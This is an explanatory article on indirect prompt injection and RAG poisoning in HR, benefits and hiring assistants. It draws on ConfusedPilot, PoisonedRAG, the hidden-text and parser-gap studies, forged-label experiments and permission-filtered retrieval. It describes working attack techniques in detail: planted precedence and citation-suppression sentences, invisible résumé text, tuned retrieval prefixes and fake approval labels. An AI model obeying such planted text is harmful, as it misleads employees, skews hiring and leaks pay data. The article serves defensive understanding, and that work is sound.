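# Prompt injection through files in workplace assistants for HR, benefits and hiring

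## How a workplace assistant reads a file, and why the file can steer it

Many employers now give their staff a chat assistant, a language-model application that answers employees' questions or does tasks for them using the company's own files. These files include the employee handbook, the benefits guide and the leave policy, and at some firms also pay records and job applications. The assistant saves HR staff from answering the same questions repeatedly. When it reads a file, the words in that file become part of the input that determines what the model writes next.

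Prompt injection attacks exploit this. An attacker gets a language model to read text that changes what the model does, against the wishes of the people who run it or rely on it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a document, and it takes effect when an innocent person asks the model a question. HR departments have more reason than most to worry about the indirect kind, because much of what they read comes from people who want something from them.

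Planted text can be an instruction injection, which gives the model a command, such as to recommend a candidate. It can also be a data injection, which supplies a false or hidden fact, such as a wrong figure for parental leave. A data injection contains no command, so a security tool that scans documents for suspicious commands won't detect it.

Most of the published evidence is about general office assistants or test systems that researchers built themselves, rather than products made for HR. The main reason to think the findings carry over is that HR products use much the same underlying technology.

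### An example company

Take a company with one assistant and four files. Ana works there, Ben is an HR officer, and Carl has applied for a job.

| File | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| HR handbook page on leave | HR | Everyone |
| Staff note with tips on leave | Any employee | Everyone |
| Pay-band sheet | HR | HR only |
| Carl's résumé | Carl, before he sends it | HR only |

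For the three internal files, those columns are the company's access-control list, which records the people and groups that may read or change a document. An untrusted file is one whose author has no authority to direct the assistant. Carl's résumé is a clear example. The staff note is also untrusted, even though it sits on the company's own server and Ana's colleagues wrote it, because nobody authorized them to direct the assistant.

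### From the file to the answer

A file reaches the model by one of two routes. Ben can upload Carl's résumé to a chat and ask for a summary, which puts the résumé's text more or less directly into the model's input. Or the company can load its files in advance into a knowledge base, an indexed set of documents. The assistant then usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): when someone asks a question, it searches the knowledge base for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before answering. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems and ways to defend them.

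Both routes begin with text extraction. A Word, Excel or PDF file is a bundle of markup, fonts and coordinates, and a program (called an extractor, parser or loader, more or less interchangeably) pulls plain text out of it. The alternative is to have a vision model read an image of every page. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extraction, and most applications use extraction.

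On the indexing route, software then cuts the text into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, a large chunk can obscure its main point and a small one can split an idea. An attacker often cannot see where the software will cut the text. According to *Confundo* (2026), a paper on poisoning RAG systems, a cut in the middle of planted text can leave fragments that the search is less likely to return.

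Next comes embedding. A separate model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Ana asks something, the system embeds her question too and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of the chunk. The dot product q · d multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

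Suppose Ana asks how many weeks of parental leave she gets, and her question has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The numbers in this example are invented, and real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Every vector here has length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.

| Chunk | Vector | Similarity to Ana's question |
|---|---|---|
| Staff note: "How many weeks of parental leave do I get? Ten, since the spring." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
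| Handbook page: "Eligible employees may take 16 weeks of paid leave following a birth or adoption." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Pay-band sheet: a row of salary limits | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 |
| Carl's résumé: his last job | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 |

For the staff note, the sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Many systems also use a second model to re-sort the highest-scoring chunks. The system then keeps the top few chunks, which in this case are the staff note and the handbook page.

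The note outranks the handbook page because its author wrote out Ana's question almost word for word, while the handbook uses drier policy language. The formula doesn't take into account who wrote or approved a chunk. The pay-band sheet is in the same index and ranks lower only because Ana asked about something else. A question about salaries would raise its score, and whether Ana then saw the figures would depend on a separate permission check.

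The assistant's software now joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the two chunks and Ana's question into one prompt, and the model generates an answer from it. The prompt contains two figures, ten weeks and sixteen weeks. Only the sixteen-week figure has HR's authority, but nothing in the prompt shows this unless the developer has marked the difference. If the system had kept only one chunk, the prompt would have contained only the ten-week figure.

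Mu and colleagues describe two conditions an attacker must meet. The planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and it must then be misleading enough to override what the model already knows. The second condition is easier to meet for questions about company policy, because a model doesn't learn in training how much leave a particular employer grants. The planted text mainly has to override the handbook chunk instead. The first condition doesn't apply to uploaded files. Ben gives Carl's résumé to the assistant directly, so no search has to return it.

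Some assistants can also take actions, such as searching a folder, sending an email or updating an applicant's record. The developer gives the model a list of tools for these actions, and the model requests one by writing its name and inputs in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. If text in the prompt changes what the model writes, it can therefore change what the software does.

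### Instructions and data in one stream

A recruiter who found a line in Carl's résumé ordering the reader to hire him would ignore it, because she knows that Carl wrote it and that he doesn't give her orders. The model's input has no such separation between sources. The system prompt, the documents and the user's message are joined into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the lack of a run-time mechanism for telling trusted instructions apart from untrusted content.

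A developer can put headings or delimiters around the résumé and train the model to treat the text between them as data rather than instructions. This helps somewhat, but the delimiters are tokens in the same sequence as the résumé. Treating the text between them as data is only a tendency the model learned in training, and no separate program enforces it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence submitted for translation redirected the model to a different task. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a username, and careless code pastes them into a query that the database then runs. Databases have a good remedy, the parameterised query, which passes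 the command and the data separately.

Willison wanted the same for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how current models work. There had already been an early public example of prompt injection, involving a recruitment startup's Twitter bot. The bot answered any mention of remote work, and users quickly found that they could dictate its replies.

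In Goodside's examples, the person typing the prompt also supplied the hostile text. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker without access to the chat could plant text where an application would fetch it. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this. In tests on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves, the planted text could alter the application's behaviour and control whether and how it called other programs. The delivery routes they describe include web pages that a search returns, emails that an assistant processes and private documentation files that a model retrieves. They also found that the Bing sidebar, which could read whatever page the user had open, picked up instructions on the page that the user could not see.

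Greshake soon tried the same thing with a résumé, as Hackaday reported in *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* (2023). He added white text to a PDF résumé in a tiny font, overlaid several times, and the Bing sidebar then answered yes when asked whether to hire the candidate. With another block of text, full of phrases that normally close a document, he got the summarising tool Quillbot to write about puppies. He tested these general-purpose tools, not an employer's screening system. Real applicants have since hidden text in their résumés, and researchers have begun to count them.

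### Three harms, and who can place the file

The first harm is a wrong answer, which leads Ana to plan around ten weeks of leave when she has sixteen. Ahmed and colleagues stress that a single poisoned document affects every user whose question retrieves it, so one edit to the staff note can mislead a large part of the workforce. In 2024, researchers demonstrated an attack of this type, called ConfusedPilot, on a general office assistant.

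A swayed judgment is harder to catch than a wrong number, because Ana can check a number against the handbook, but Ben has no reference for how impressive Carl should seem. In Securelist's *What is prompt injection?*, the security firm Kaspersky says job seekers plant text asking for a higher score, a move to the next stage, or a place in the table of approved applicants. It also repeats a story, which it calls anecdotal, that people got through older screening software by adding the name of a prestigious school in invisible type, which is effectively a data injection.

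The most serious harm is a leak or an unauthorised action. Carl isn't allowed to see the pay-band sheet, but Ben is, and the assistant runs with Ben's permissions when he uses it. Suppose that text in Carl's résumé leads the assistant to open the sheet and send the salaries in a message to an address Carl controls. The access-control list has worked correctly, since it checks Ben's permissions, but the salaries have still left the company. Security engineers use the term "exfiltration" for moving data to a place the attacker can read. They call an assistant in this position a "confused deputy", meaning a program that is tricked into using its broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Greshake and colleagues described the same weakness when they called language models "vulnerable gatekeepers" to the systems behind them, and they expected the risk to grow with the models' autonomy.

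In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park demonstrates the attack from start to finish in a laboratory. His team at the security firm Trend Micro built a test agent, Pandora, and gave it a Word file whose name marked it as an actor's CV. The file contained Python code. When a user's query triggered the code, the agent ran it, sent sensitive data to a server standing in for the attacker's, and answered "Task complete", the reply specified in the code. The conditions favoured the attack because Pandora could run any code and reach the internet, and the triggering query was itself crafted. The test used no employer's records, and there appears to be no public record of such a leak from a live HR or payroll assistant.

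Applicants are the most obvious people who can place a file, but others can too. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on poisoning document stores, names company wikis, shared documentation and imports from third parties as private sources that the operator may not fully control. In HR, the people who can add files to such sources include Ana's colleagues and the benefits vendor whose plan guide goes into the knowledge base every year. None of them needs access to the model or the servers. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) raises a case specific to HR, in which a document that someone submits during a workplace investigation could direct the AI tool to ignore contradictory evidence.

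Someone using a stolen account can write wherever its owner can. Ana's login would let them edit the staff note, and Ben's would let them put the false figure in the handbook page, the company's most authoritative source. This route is inferred from how permissions work, not from a documented HR case.

### What a person sees and what a parser extracts

Ben could read Carl's whole résumé before uploading it and still miss the planted text, because his PDF viewer follows the settings that control how, or whether, text appears on the page. The extractor collects characters from inside the file and often ignores those settings.

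The simplest tricks use text that Ben can't see but an extractor may still read. White text on a white background is invisible to him, but an extractor that discards colour passes the words on like any others. Text at or near zero size works the same way. Text can also sit beyond the edge of the page, where the viewer crops it and the extractor may not. PDFs allow layers that an author can switch off, and a text mode that draws nothing. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, uses both as test cases, along with a font that draws every character as a blank. Word has a "hidden" formatting option, and Park reports that ChatGPT could read and act on text with that setting. An author can also put text where people seldom look, such as in a document's metadata or the description attached to an image.

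In tests, such tricks often got past the loaders that RAG systems use. For *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) attacked five popular loaders with 19 techniques in Word, HTML and PDF files, and succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The techniques fall into two groups. Content injection adds text that a person does not see, while content obfuscation tampers with visible text so that the parser gets something different. Examples of obfuscation in the study's public code, in Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, include invisible characters inside words, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and control characters that reverse the direction of text. The team also tested six complete RAG systems, including the commercial services NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, and reports high success rates.

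The study's 74.4% is an average across all its scenarios, but an employer typically runs one loader, which may do better or worse than the average. An attacker can also choose which techniques to use and put several into one file. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) counts six techniques in the study that apply to Word files, and notes that neither the study nor similar work examined Excel or PowerPoint files, which HR also handles daily.

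Even without hidden text, software can extract different words from a PDF than a person sees on the page. A PDF stores character codes, and the font determines what shape each code draws. A separate table, used for search and copy-and-paste, determines which letter each code becomes when software extracts the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree, so a page that shows the word "SAFE" can yield the word "FRAUD". The extracted text can also be out of order, because the file may not list the pieces of a two-column page in the sequence a reader would follow. Many résumés have two columns.

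Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, catalogued 25 such gaps between the drawn page and the extracted text. They tested the gaps on 16 PDF processing set-ups and seven commercial AI services. The tests used false claims and no commands, so they were data injections. Each gap worked on at least one set-up, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. The software that prepared the document mattered more than the choice of model. One web service seemed safe with short PDFs but used the extracted text when documents were long enough. An employer who tests an assistant on a one-page résumé could easily miss that.

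Li did comparable work on Office files with ten widely used extractors. He found 19 kinds of location where at least one extractor picks up text that a person cannot see in the normal view, and 12 where at least one drops text that a person can see. The dropped text includes footers and footnotes, where a benefits guide might well list its exceptions. A spreadsheet cell can also store 1,000,000 but have a number format that displays it as $1,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on the stored value. If that cell held a salary ceiling, the assistant would quote a different figure from the one HR approved on screen.

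Li then built five misleading documents, none containing an instruction, and in October 2026 gave each one ten times to each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. The systems adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy in 64% of the 400 trials. The rate ranged from 22% for Google's coding agent Antigravity to 100% for Gemini, and was 80% for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant. The number-format trick worked most often, in 88% of its trials across all eight systems. The percentages for single products are rough because each attack had only one test document, but every product failed at least once.

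Software that flagged every such feature would be of little use. In a sample of 2,229 real files, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word documents and formally hidden text in 7% of Word documents. To tell Carl's résumé from an honest one, somebody has to compare the extracted text with the visible page. In hiring, one person may well open the file and another act on the summary, and then neither is in a position to notice a mismatch.

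## 2024: shared documents that change answers about policy and pay

Anyone who can share a company document can write a false one in plain view. If the assistant's search retrieves it, colleagues may get their answers from it without ever opening the file. In August 2024, a team from the University of Texas at Austin and the security firm Symmetry Systems presented this kind of attack at the hacker conference DEF CON. The target was Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant rather than an HR product.

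### A false sales report in Copilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker is an employee who only creates a document and shares it with colleagues. She doesn't break into an account, tamper with the model or type anything into her victim's chat, and she doesn't need access to the victim's other files. The victim is a colleague who trusts Copilot's answers. The team chose an insider partly because vendors were concentrating on outsiders. Microsoft's documentation, for example, stressed how Copilot protects company data from vendors, governments and other external parties.

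The demonstration is set in a fictional company that sells fleece jackets. A regional manager reports that fourth-quarter revenue rose in all three parts of her region, and she plans to expand. A saleswoman who works under her writes a second report in the same format, but with lower revenue figures, declines instead of increases, and a decision to close the region's sales operation. She shares it with the company's sales director, who then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

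The first attempt relied on the false report alone, which was a pure data injection. It failed because Copilot also retrieved the genuine report and gave the director both versions, with a link to each. He would presumably have asked why they disagreed.

The saleswoman then adds a sentence to her report saying that it takes precedence over all other documents and that nothing else should be cited. Copilot then told the director that sales were falling and the company planned to shut down in the region, without mentioning the manager's report. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle and end of the document. The team also tried variants that called the false report the most recent one or the only correct one.

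Copilot still linked to the saleswoman's file, so the director could have seen who wrote it. The second added sentence was an instruction not to cite the document for privacy reasons, and Copilot then gave the false answer without a link. RoyChowdhury and colleagues think omitting the link may make the answer more convincing, because the director could mistake it for Copilot's own general knowledge. If he rejects every answer that lacks a source, Copilot isn't much use to him. When a third addition labelled the false report confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though the genuine report had no such label.

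Copilot's index lags behind the files themselves, so in the example Copilot kept presenting the false information after someone deleted the report. It named the honest manager as the author and gave a link that no longer opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* warned that the attack can persist after someone removes the malicious content. In the team's measurements, it persisted for only about 42 seconds after someone deleted the file, and about 74 seconds when someone cut the false passage and kept the file. Because of the same lag, genuine confidential text stayed available through Copilot for up to about three minutes after its removal.

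Copies are a more lasting problem. If the director saves Copilot's answer in a planning document, the company has a second file with the false claim, written in good faith by a senior person. Copilot can retrieve that file the next time someone asks, even if the saleswoman has deleted her original.

The paper gives good reason to think the attack works, but little information about how often. Its measurements are mostly of timing, on a shared drive with 100 to 500 genuine documents on the topic. Copilot's answers changed 74 seconds after the attacker added one false document to 100 genuine ones, and 336 seconds after she added five to 500. When she could open only half of the 500 genuine documents, the change took 587 seconds, so restricting her access slowed the attack but didn't prevent it.

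The sample reply printed after the successful attack is also odd, because it gives the genuine revenue for each area next to the false claim that revenue had fallen. The paper doesn't discuss this. It could be a copying mistake, or Copilot may have blended the two reports even though it never cited the genuine one. The latest version of the paper, from October 2024, is still somewhat unfinished, with an editing note left in the heading of the section on deleted files. The results describe Copilot as it was in 2024, although Li found in tests two years later that it still often adopted false readings from misleading files.

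### The same attack on a leave policy

Nothing in the demonstration depends on the subject being jackets. The transfer to HR that follows is an illustration, not a reported case.

If nobody changes the handbook page or the staff note, the assistant might well show Ana both figures, sixteen weeks and ten, with links, as Copilot did at first. She would then ask HR which was right. Suppose a colleague edits the note to claim that it replaces the handbook page. Ana may then see only the ten weeks. If the colleague also adds a line that suppresses the citation, she can't tell that the figure came from a note that any employee can edit. If the colleague marks the note as confidential, the assistant may refuse to answer any questions about parental leave, but Ana would at least notice that. If Ben has pasted the ten-week answer into a list of frequently asked questions, it will stay there even after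 the note is deleted.

Telling the model to ignore all instructions in documents would be too crude, because a user may want it to follow some of them. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a tutorial on summarising sales reports. An HR handbook is full of similar sentences, such as "use this form", "ask your manager first" and "the 2026 edition replaces the 2025 edition". The last makes nearly the same claim as the saleswoman's added sentence, but the assistant ought to believe it when HR writes it.

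On its *ConfusedPilot* project page, the team reports the same problem in RAG systems built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, and mostly blames badly configured access control and data security. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the team's own demonstration. The saleswoman used only the ordinary right to share a document, and the director was entitled to read it, so limits on reading would not have stopped her. Infosecurity Magazine lists the researchers' suggested remedies, of which the more relevant are limits on who can upload or change the documents an assistant uses, and human review of its answers before an important decision.

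### Being retrieved, then prevailing

The failed first attempt met only one of the two conditions that Mu and colleagues set out. The search returned the false report, but the report didn't prevail over the genuine one. An earlier attack, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), aimed to meet both conditions. In its basic form, the planted text starts with the expected question, which brings the text's vector closer to the question's vector. The rest of the text is a passage written by a language model to support the attacker's chosen answer.

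PoisonedRAG tested this on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. It planted five texts for each target question among 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Five other attacks tested for comparison each succeeded on less than 70%.

If a system keeps only the top five passages, five planted texts that all rank highly can fill every place, even in a store of 2.7 million. The model then has no genuine passage to weigh them against. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% success rate on the same question set using a single planted text with the question at the front. That result and the five-text result come from separate experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much crowding out genuine passages contributes.

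Later attacks try to succeed with a single text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, which is easier to place and harder to notice. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also uses one document and targets the second condition by making that document look trustworthy, with a chain of supporting evidence and signs of institutional authority. By October 2026, *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) was using PoisonedRAG as one of the older attacks it aimed to outperform.

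These success rates don't translate directly to a company's files because most of the experiments use public collections of Wikipedia passages or web pages. *Confundo* warns that chunking weakens the earlier attacks, so testing with them could give an employer a false sense of security. In one small test in late 2024, researchers tried data poisoning on an institution's own assistant, Mississippi State University's BarkPlug, but their write-up is a three-page proof of concept.

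### Whether planted text surfaces under ordinary questions

Many demonstrations of indirect prompt injection don't test whether the assistant would retrieve the planted text during normal use. The experimenters put the text directly into the prompt, or have the user ask about the latest email, which is the one that contains it. Chang and colleagues studied what happens when people ask their usual questions of a large collection of documents.

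They used eleven public test collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions from each. For each question they planted one text, a command to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. On its own, this text never appeared among the top five results in any collection.

Their attack adds a short string of tokens to the front of the planted text, chosen only to make the search return it. In the notation of the previous section, the planted text gets into the top K results when

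similarity(q, x + d) > s_K

where q is the question, d is the planted text, x is the added string, and s_K is the similarity score of the K-th best genuine passage. Ana's question shows what this means. The two best genuine chunks, the handbook page and the pay-band sheet, scored 0.80 and 0.35. If the system keeps two chunks, a planted text needs to score only a little over 0.35 to get in beside the handbook page. To push the handbook page out with a single text, when the system keeps one chunk, it needs more than 0.80.

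The attacker can find a good string without access to the embedding model's internals, as long as she can send it text and get vectors back. The program draws 5,000 random strings of ten tokens, puts each in front of the planted text, and measures the similarity to the target question. It then keeps the best fifth and makes their tokens more likely in the next draw. The full search takes 30 rounds, or 150,000 measurements, which cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model.

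With strings of five to ten tokens, the search returned the planted text almost every time in seven of the eleven collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach success rates that were typically above 80%. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the number of documents made no visible difference. In the web-search collection MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage scored about 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed. Genuine passages in a company handbook may be easier to outrank, because a company usually has one page on parental leave rather than dozens. Chang and colleagues didn't test company handbooks, so this is an inference from how the attack works.

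When the search returned the planted text, most of the eleven language models tested gave the attacker's answer nearly every time. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial assistants of 2026.

The attacker needs to know or guess the embedding model, which makes the attack harder in practice. Strings tuned on a small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's embeddings. Strings tuned on OpenAI's embeddings succeeded an average of 74% of the time across the models tested. An outsider such as Carl probably doesn't know which model the employer uses, but an employee might be able to find out.

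The finding that untuned text never surfaces is much less reassuring about false policies than about generic commands. A command to say "Yes" scores badly because it has nothing to do with anyone's question, while a false note about parental leave is relevant to any question on that topic. The staff note in the example scored 0.96 just by repeating Ana's question in plain words, and ConfusedPilot's false report needed no special string either.

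The same distinction limits one simple defence, which is to combine vector search with an older method that counts shared keywords. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), this cut the retrieval of mathematically tuned planted text from 38% to 0%, in 50 trials on a collection of questions and answers about computer security. The tuned text contains strings of odd tokens that share few keywords with a real question. Keyword search would probably make a false leave policy in ordinary English easier to retrieve, because the policy would share many keywords with questions about leave. The paper's other results varied a lot between collections, and some rest on as few as nine trials.

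### Documents that carry their own seal of approval

The saleswoman's added sentence was a command, which a security filter might catch. An attacker can also get an assistant to believe a document by adding the labels that a company's software uses for trusted material. In June 2026, Zhu's *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* tested the effect of text in a document that imitates these labels, such as a line marking its source as verified or its contents as approved for quotation. Such a line is a data injection about the document's own status.

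Planted labels can work because the system's own labels are in the same prompt as the document's text. If a genuine label and a planted one both say "official source", the model can tell them apart only by their position and the surrounding text.

Zhu measured this with fake credentials, such as made-up access keys. In each test, the system prompt prohibited the model from revealing exact values, a document contained a fake credential, and the user's question invited the model to copy it. He compared the answers with and without the forged labels around the credential on six model settings, usually with 200 samples per condition. He also ran conventional planted commands for comparison.

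| Model setting | Disclosure with forged labels (average) | Disclosure with planted commands (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0% | 13.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7% | 72.8% |

The high figures in the lower half of the table are partly misleading because some of those models, GLM-4.7 almost always, readily disclosed the value without a forged label. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose disclosure rate rose from 0.5% to 28.0% in one experiment when the user pressed for an exact copy. Qwen3.5-397B disclosed the value 68.0% of the time with no label, 69.0% with a nonsense label, and 91.5% with a label permitting disclosure. The label's meaning therefore had an effect beyond that of adding text.

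Forged labels were also harder to detect than commands. Zhu tested two models as injection detectors on the planted texts. The DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the commands and 2.0% of the forged labels. The Gemini detector flagged 100% of the commands and 68.2% of the forged labels.

How the prompt presented the document also made a large difference. When the prompt stated that labels inside documents are data and can't change the system's policy, disclosure on DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 19.0% to 0.2% under forged labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% under planted commands. A general warning about untrusted text was less dependable, and on Qwen3.5-397B it raised the average disclosure rate from 85.4% to 93.5%. Even with the explicit statement about labels, GLM-4.7 disclosed the value 91.5% of the time in one retrieval test.

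This single-author preprint measures whether models reveal a secret, not whether they give wrong answers about policy, but its finding could easily extend to a handbook. A colleague could add a line at the top of the staff note saying that HR approved it last month. If the model mistakes that line for the company's own label, it will treat the ten-week figure as approved when nobody approved it. Such a label is reliable only if the company keeps its record of approved sources where document authors can't edit it.

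### Altered bank details, and what counts as a payroll attack

People usually notice a wrong leave figure before it does much damage, because somebody in HR has to approve the leave, but they may not notice a wrong bank account in time. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which the attacker only had to send the victim an email. Copilot could use the mailbox to answer questions, and when the victim asked for the bank details for a payment, it gave the attacker's account instead of the right one.

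Microsoft said it was working with Bargury to assess his findings. It compared the risks to those of other techniques attackers use after breaking into a system. That comparison fits some of Bargury's other demonstrations, which started from a hijacked account, better than it fits the bank-details attack, which started with an email from a stranger.

The attack involved a payment and a general office assistant, not a payroll run. None of the researchers in this section tested a payroll or benefits product from a vendor such as Workday, ADP, SAP or Oracle. A payroll system normally takes an employee's account number from a database field, which a false sentence in a document or email doesn't change. For pay to go to the wrong account, a person would have to copy the assistant's answer into the employee's record, or the assistant would need permission to edit the record. A person could copy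 a wrong answer at any company where someone asks the assistant for an employee's bank details because that's quicker than looking them up.

Payroll diversion is also an older fraud that can be done without an AI assistant. A criminal phishes an employee's password and changes the deposit account in the payroll portal, or writes to the payroll office in the employee's name and asks for the change. The loss looks the same in the accounts as one caused by prompt injection, even though no language model was manipulated.

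## 2024 to 2025: limiting retrieval to what the employee may read

In the ConfusedPilot demonstration, the sales director was allowed to read the false report. A different problem arises when a search finds a file that the person asking may not open, such as the pay-band sheet when Ana asks about salaries. The usual remedy is permission-filtered retrieval, which returns only passages that person may read. This keeps the sheet from Ana but gives much less protection against text planted in files that she or Ben can open.

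### Copying the access list into the index

A knowledge base holds copies of the company's files. If the indexing software copies only the text, every chunk is available to every search, regardless of the original file's access-control list. The software therefore has to store that list with each chunk.

Azure AI Search is a Microsoft service that companies use to build their own assistants. In its older method of limiting results to what a user may read, the developer stores user or group names as text in each entry and filters on them. Microsoft's *Security filters for trimming results in Azure AI Search* still describes this method for systems that need it. In May 2025 Microsoft released a preview of built-in filtering. The company said that without it, developers had to resolve nested groups by hand and adjust the logic whenever someone's role changed.

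Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* sets out the steps. Ana's question goes to the search service with a token that proves who she is. The service takes her user ID from the token, looks up the groups she belongs to, and adds a filter to the search. In simplified form, a chunk d passes the filter for a user u if

u ∈ users(d) or groups(u) ∩ groups(d) ≠ ∅

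Here users(d) and groups(d) are the people and groups on the chunk's copied list, and groups(u) are the groups u belongs to. The list must name the user or at least one of her groups. Ana belongs to the group "all staff", which is on the lists for the handbook page and the staff note. The pay-band sheet lists only HR, so it passes the filter for Ben but not for Ana. If the service can't evaluate the permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered result.

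The model plays no part in this check. Planted text might get the model to search for salaries during Ana's session, but the search would still return nothing from the sheet. A system prompt instruction to keep salaries from non-HR staff would be much weaker protection, because the salaries would already be in the prompt.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose Ana asks what people in her grade earn, and the system keeps only the two highest-scoring chunks. Both are rows of the pay-band sheet, which she may not read, and a handbook passage about pay reviews ranks third. If the software searches first and filters afterwards, it picks the two rows, removes both, and gives the model nothing. If it filters first, the model gets the handbook passage. Both orders keep the sheet from Ana, but filtering first gives her a better answer.

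Filtering before the search (prefiltering) can be slower than filtering afterwards (postfiltering). Many large indexes link each vector to its near neighbours and follow those links towards the question, which avoids comparing the question with every vector. According to Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, prefiltering misses the fewest permitted results, but it may have to follow more links when the filter excludes most of the index. Postfiltering can miss permitted results then, or when the system keeps only a few results.

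A system that filters after the search can compensate by starting with a longer list. If Ana may read a share s of the passages, and those passages are spread evenly through the ranking, the search must examine about k/s candidates to find k that she may read. With a share of 3.6%, finding ten takes about 278 candidates.

Another solution is to give each role, such as HR or finance, its own index. Searches then need no permission filter, but the company stores a copy of the handbook for every role. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise. Its program starts with one shared index and repeatedly moves roles into new ones, choosing the moves that it estimates will save the most search time relative to the extra memory they use. Passages that several roles need may be stored in more than one index, and a permission filter still runs after each search.

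The test used a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. The baseline searched a single index and then filtered the results. The table shows results for searches that returned ten passages and found 95% of the correct ones.

| Simulated permissions | Average share a user may read | Memory with one index per role | HoneyBee compared with the single index |
|---|---|---|---|
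| Departments and offices in a hierarchy | 3.6% | 3.5× | 6× faster with 1.4× the memory |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.3× faster with 1.9× the memory |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | Over 2× faster with about 3× the memory |
| Job functions, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | Little to gain, as the single index was about as fast as one per role |

HoneyBee achieved its largest speed-up, 13.5 times for 1.24 times the memory, when each search returned 100 passages. Keeping a separate index for every combination of roles was fastest but took up to 408 times the memory. HoneyBee helps most when each person can read only a small share of the documents and permissions follow a clear hierarchy. Many companies have such a hierarchy, but these tests used generated permissions, not a real employer's.

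Research on the trade-off continues. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) calls an index "pure" for a role if that role may read everything in it, and compares ways to increase purity by storing some data more than once. Yalamarthi and Pappachan wrote in 2026 that vector databases still didn't fully support fine-grained access rules. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle for an HR handbook and a few benefits guides, which might come to a few thousand chunks, few enough to search every permitted one.

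### Whose permissions the search uses

An assistant can search with the employee's own identity, called delegated identity, or with a service account, which belongs to the application. A service account often has broad rights because it has to serve everyone. If the developer forgets to filter its results, an employee can receive anything the application can read. The application is then a confused deputy, even if nobody has planted malicious instructions in a file.

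In two preview versions of Azure AI Search released before November 2025, an application that sent its own service key and no user token got back every document. Microsoft acknowledges that applications that didn't check for a token could inadvertently expose results to users. Since November 2025, a search without a token returns only documents open to everyone. Administrators can still request unfiltered results to investigate faults, but they need a specific permission and must add a special header to the request.

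The program that builds the index also needs an identity. Microsoft engineers describe companies granting an application the right to read every site in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Microsoft warns that this unintentionally exposes all of the sites. The engineers gave their own program access to selected sites only. An assistant that answers questions about leave does not need to index the finance department's files.

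### Stale permissions, caches and files shared too widely

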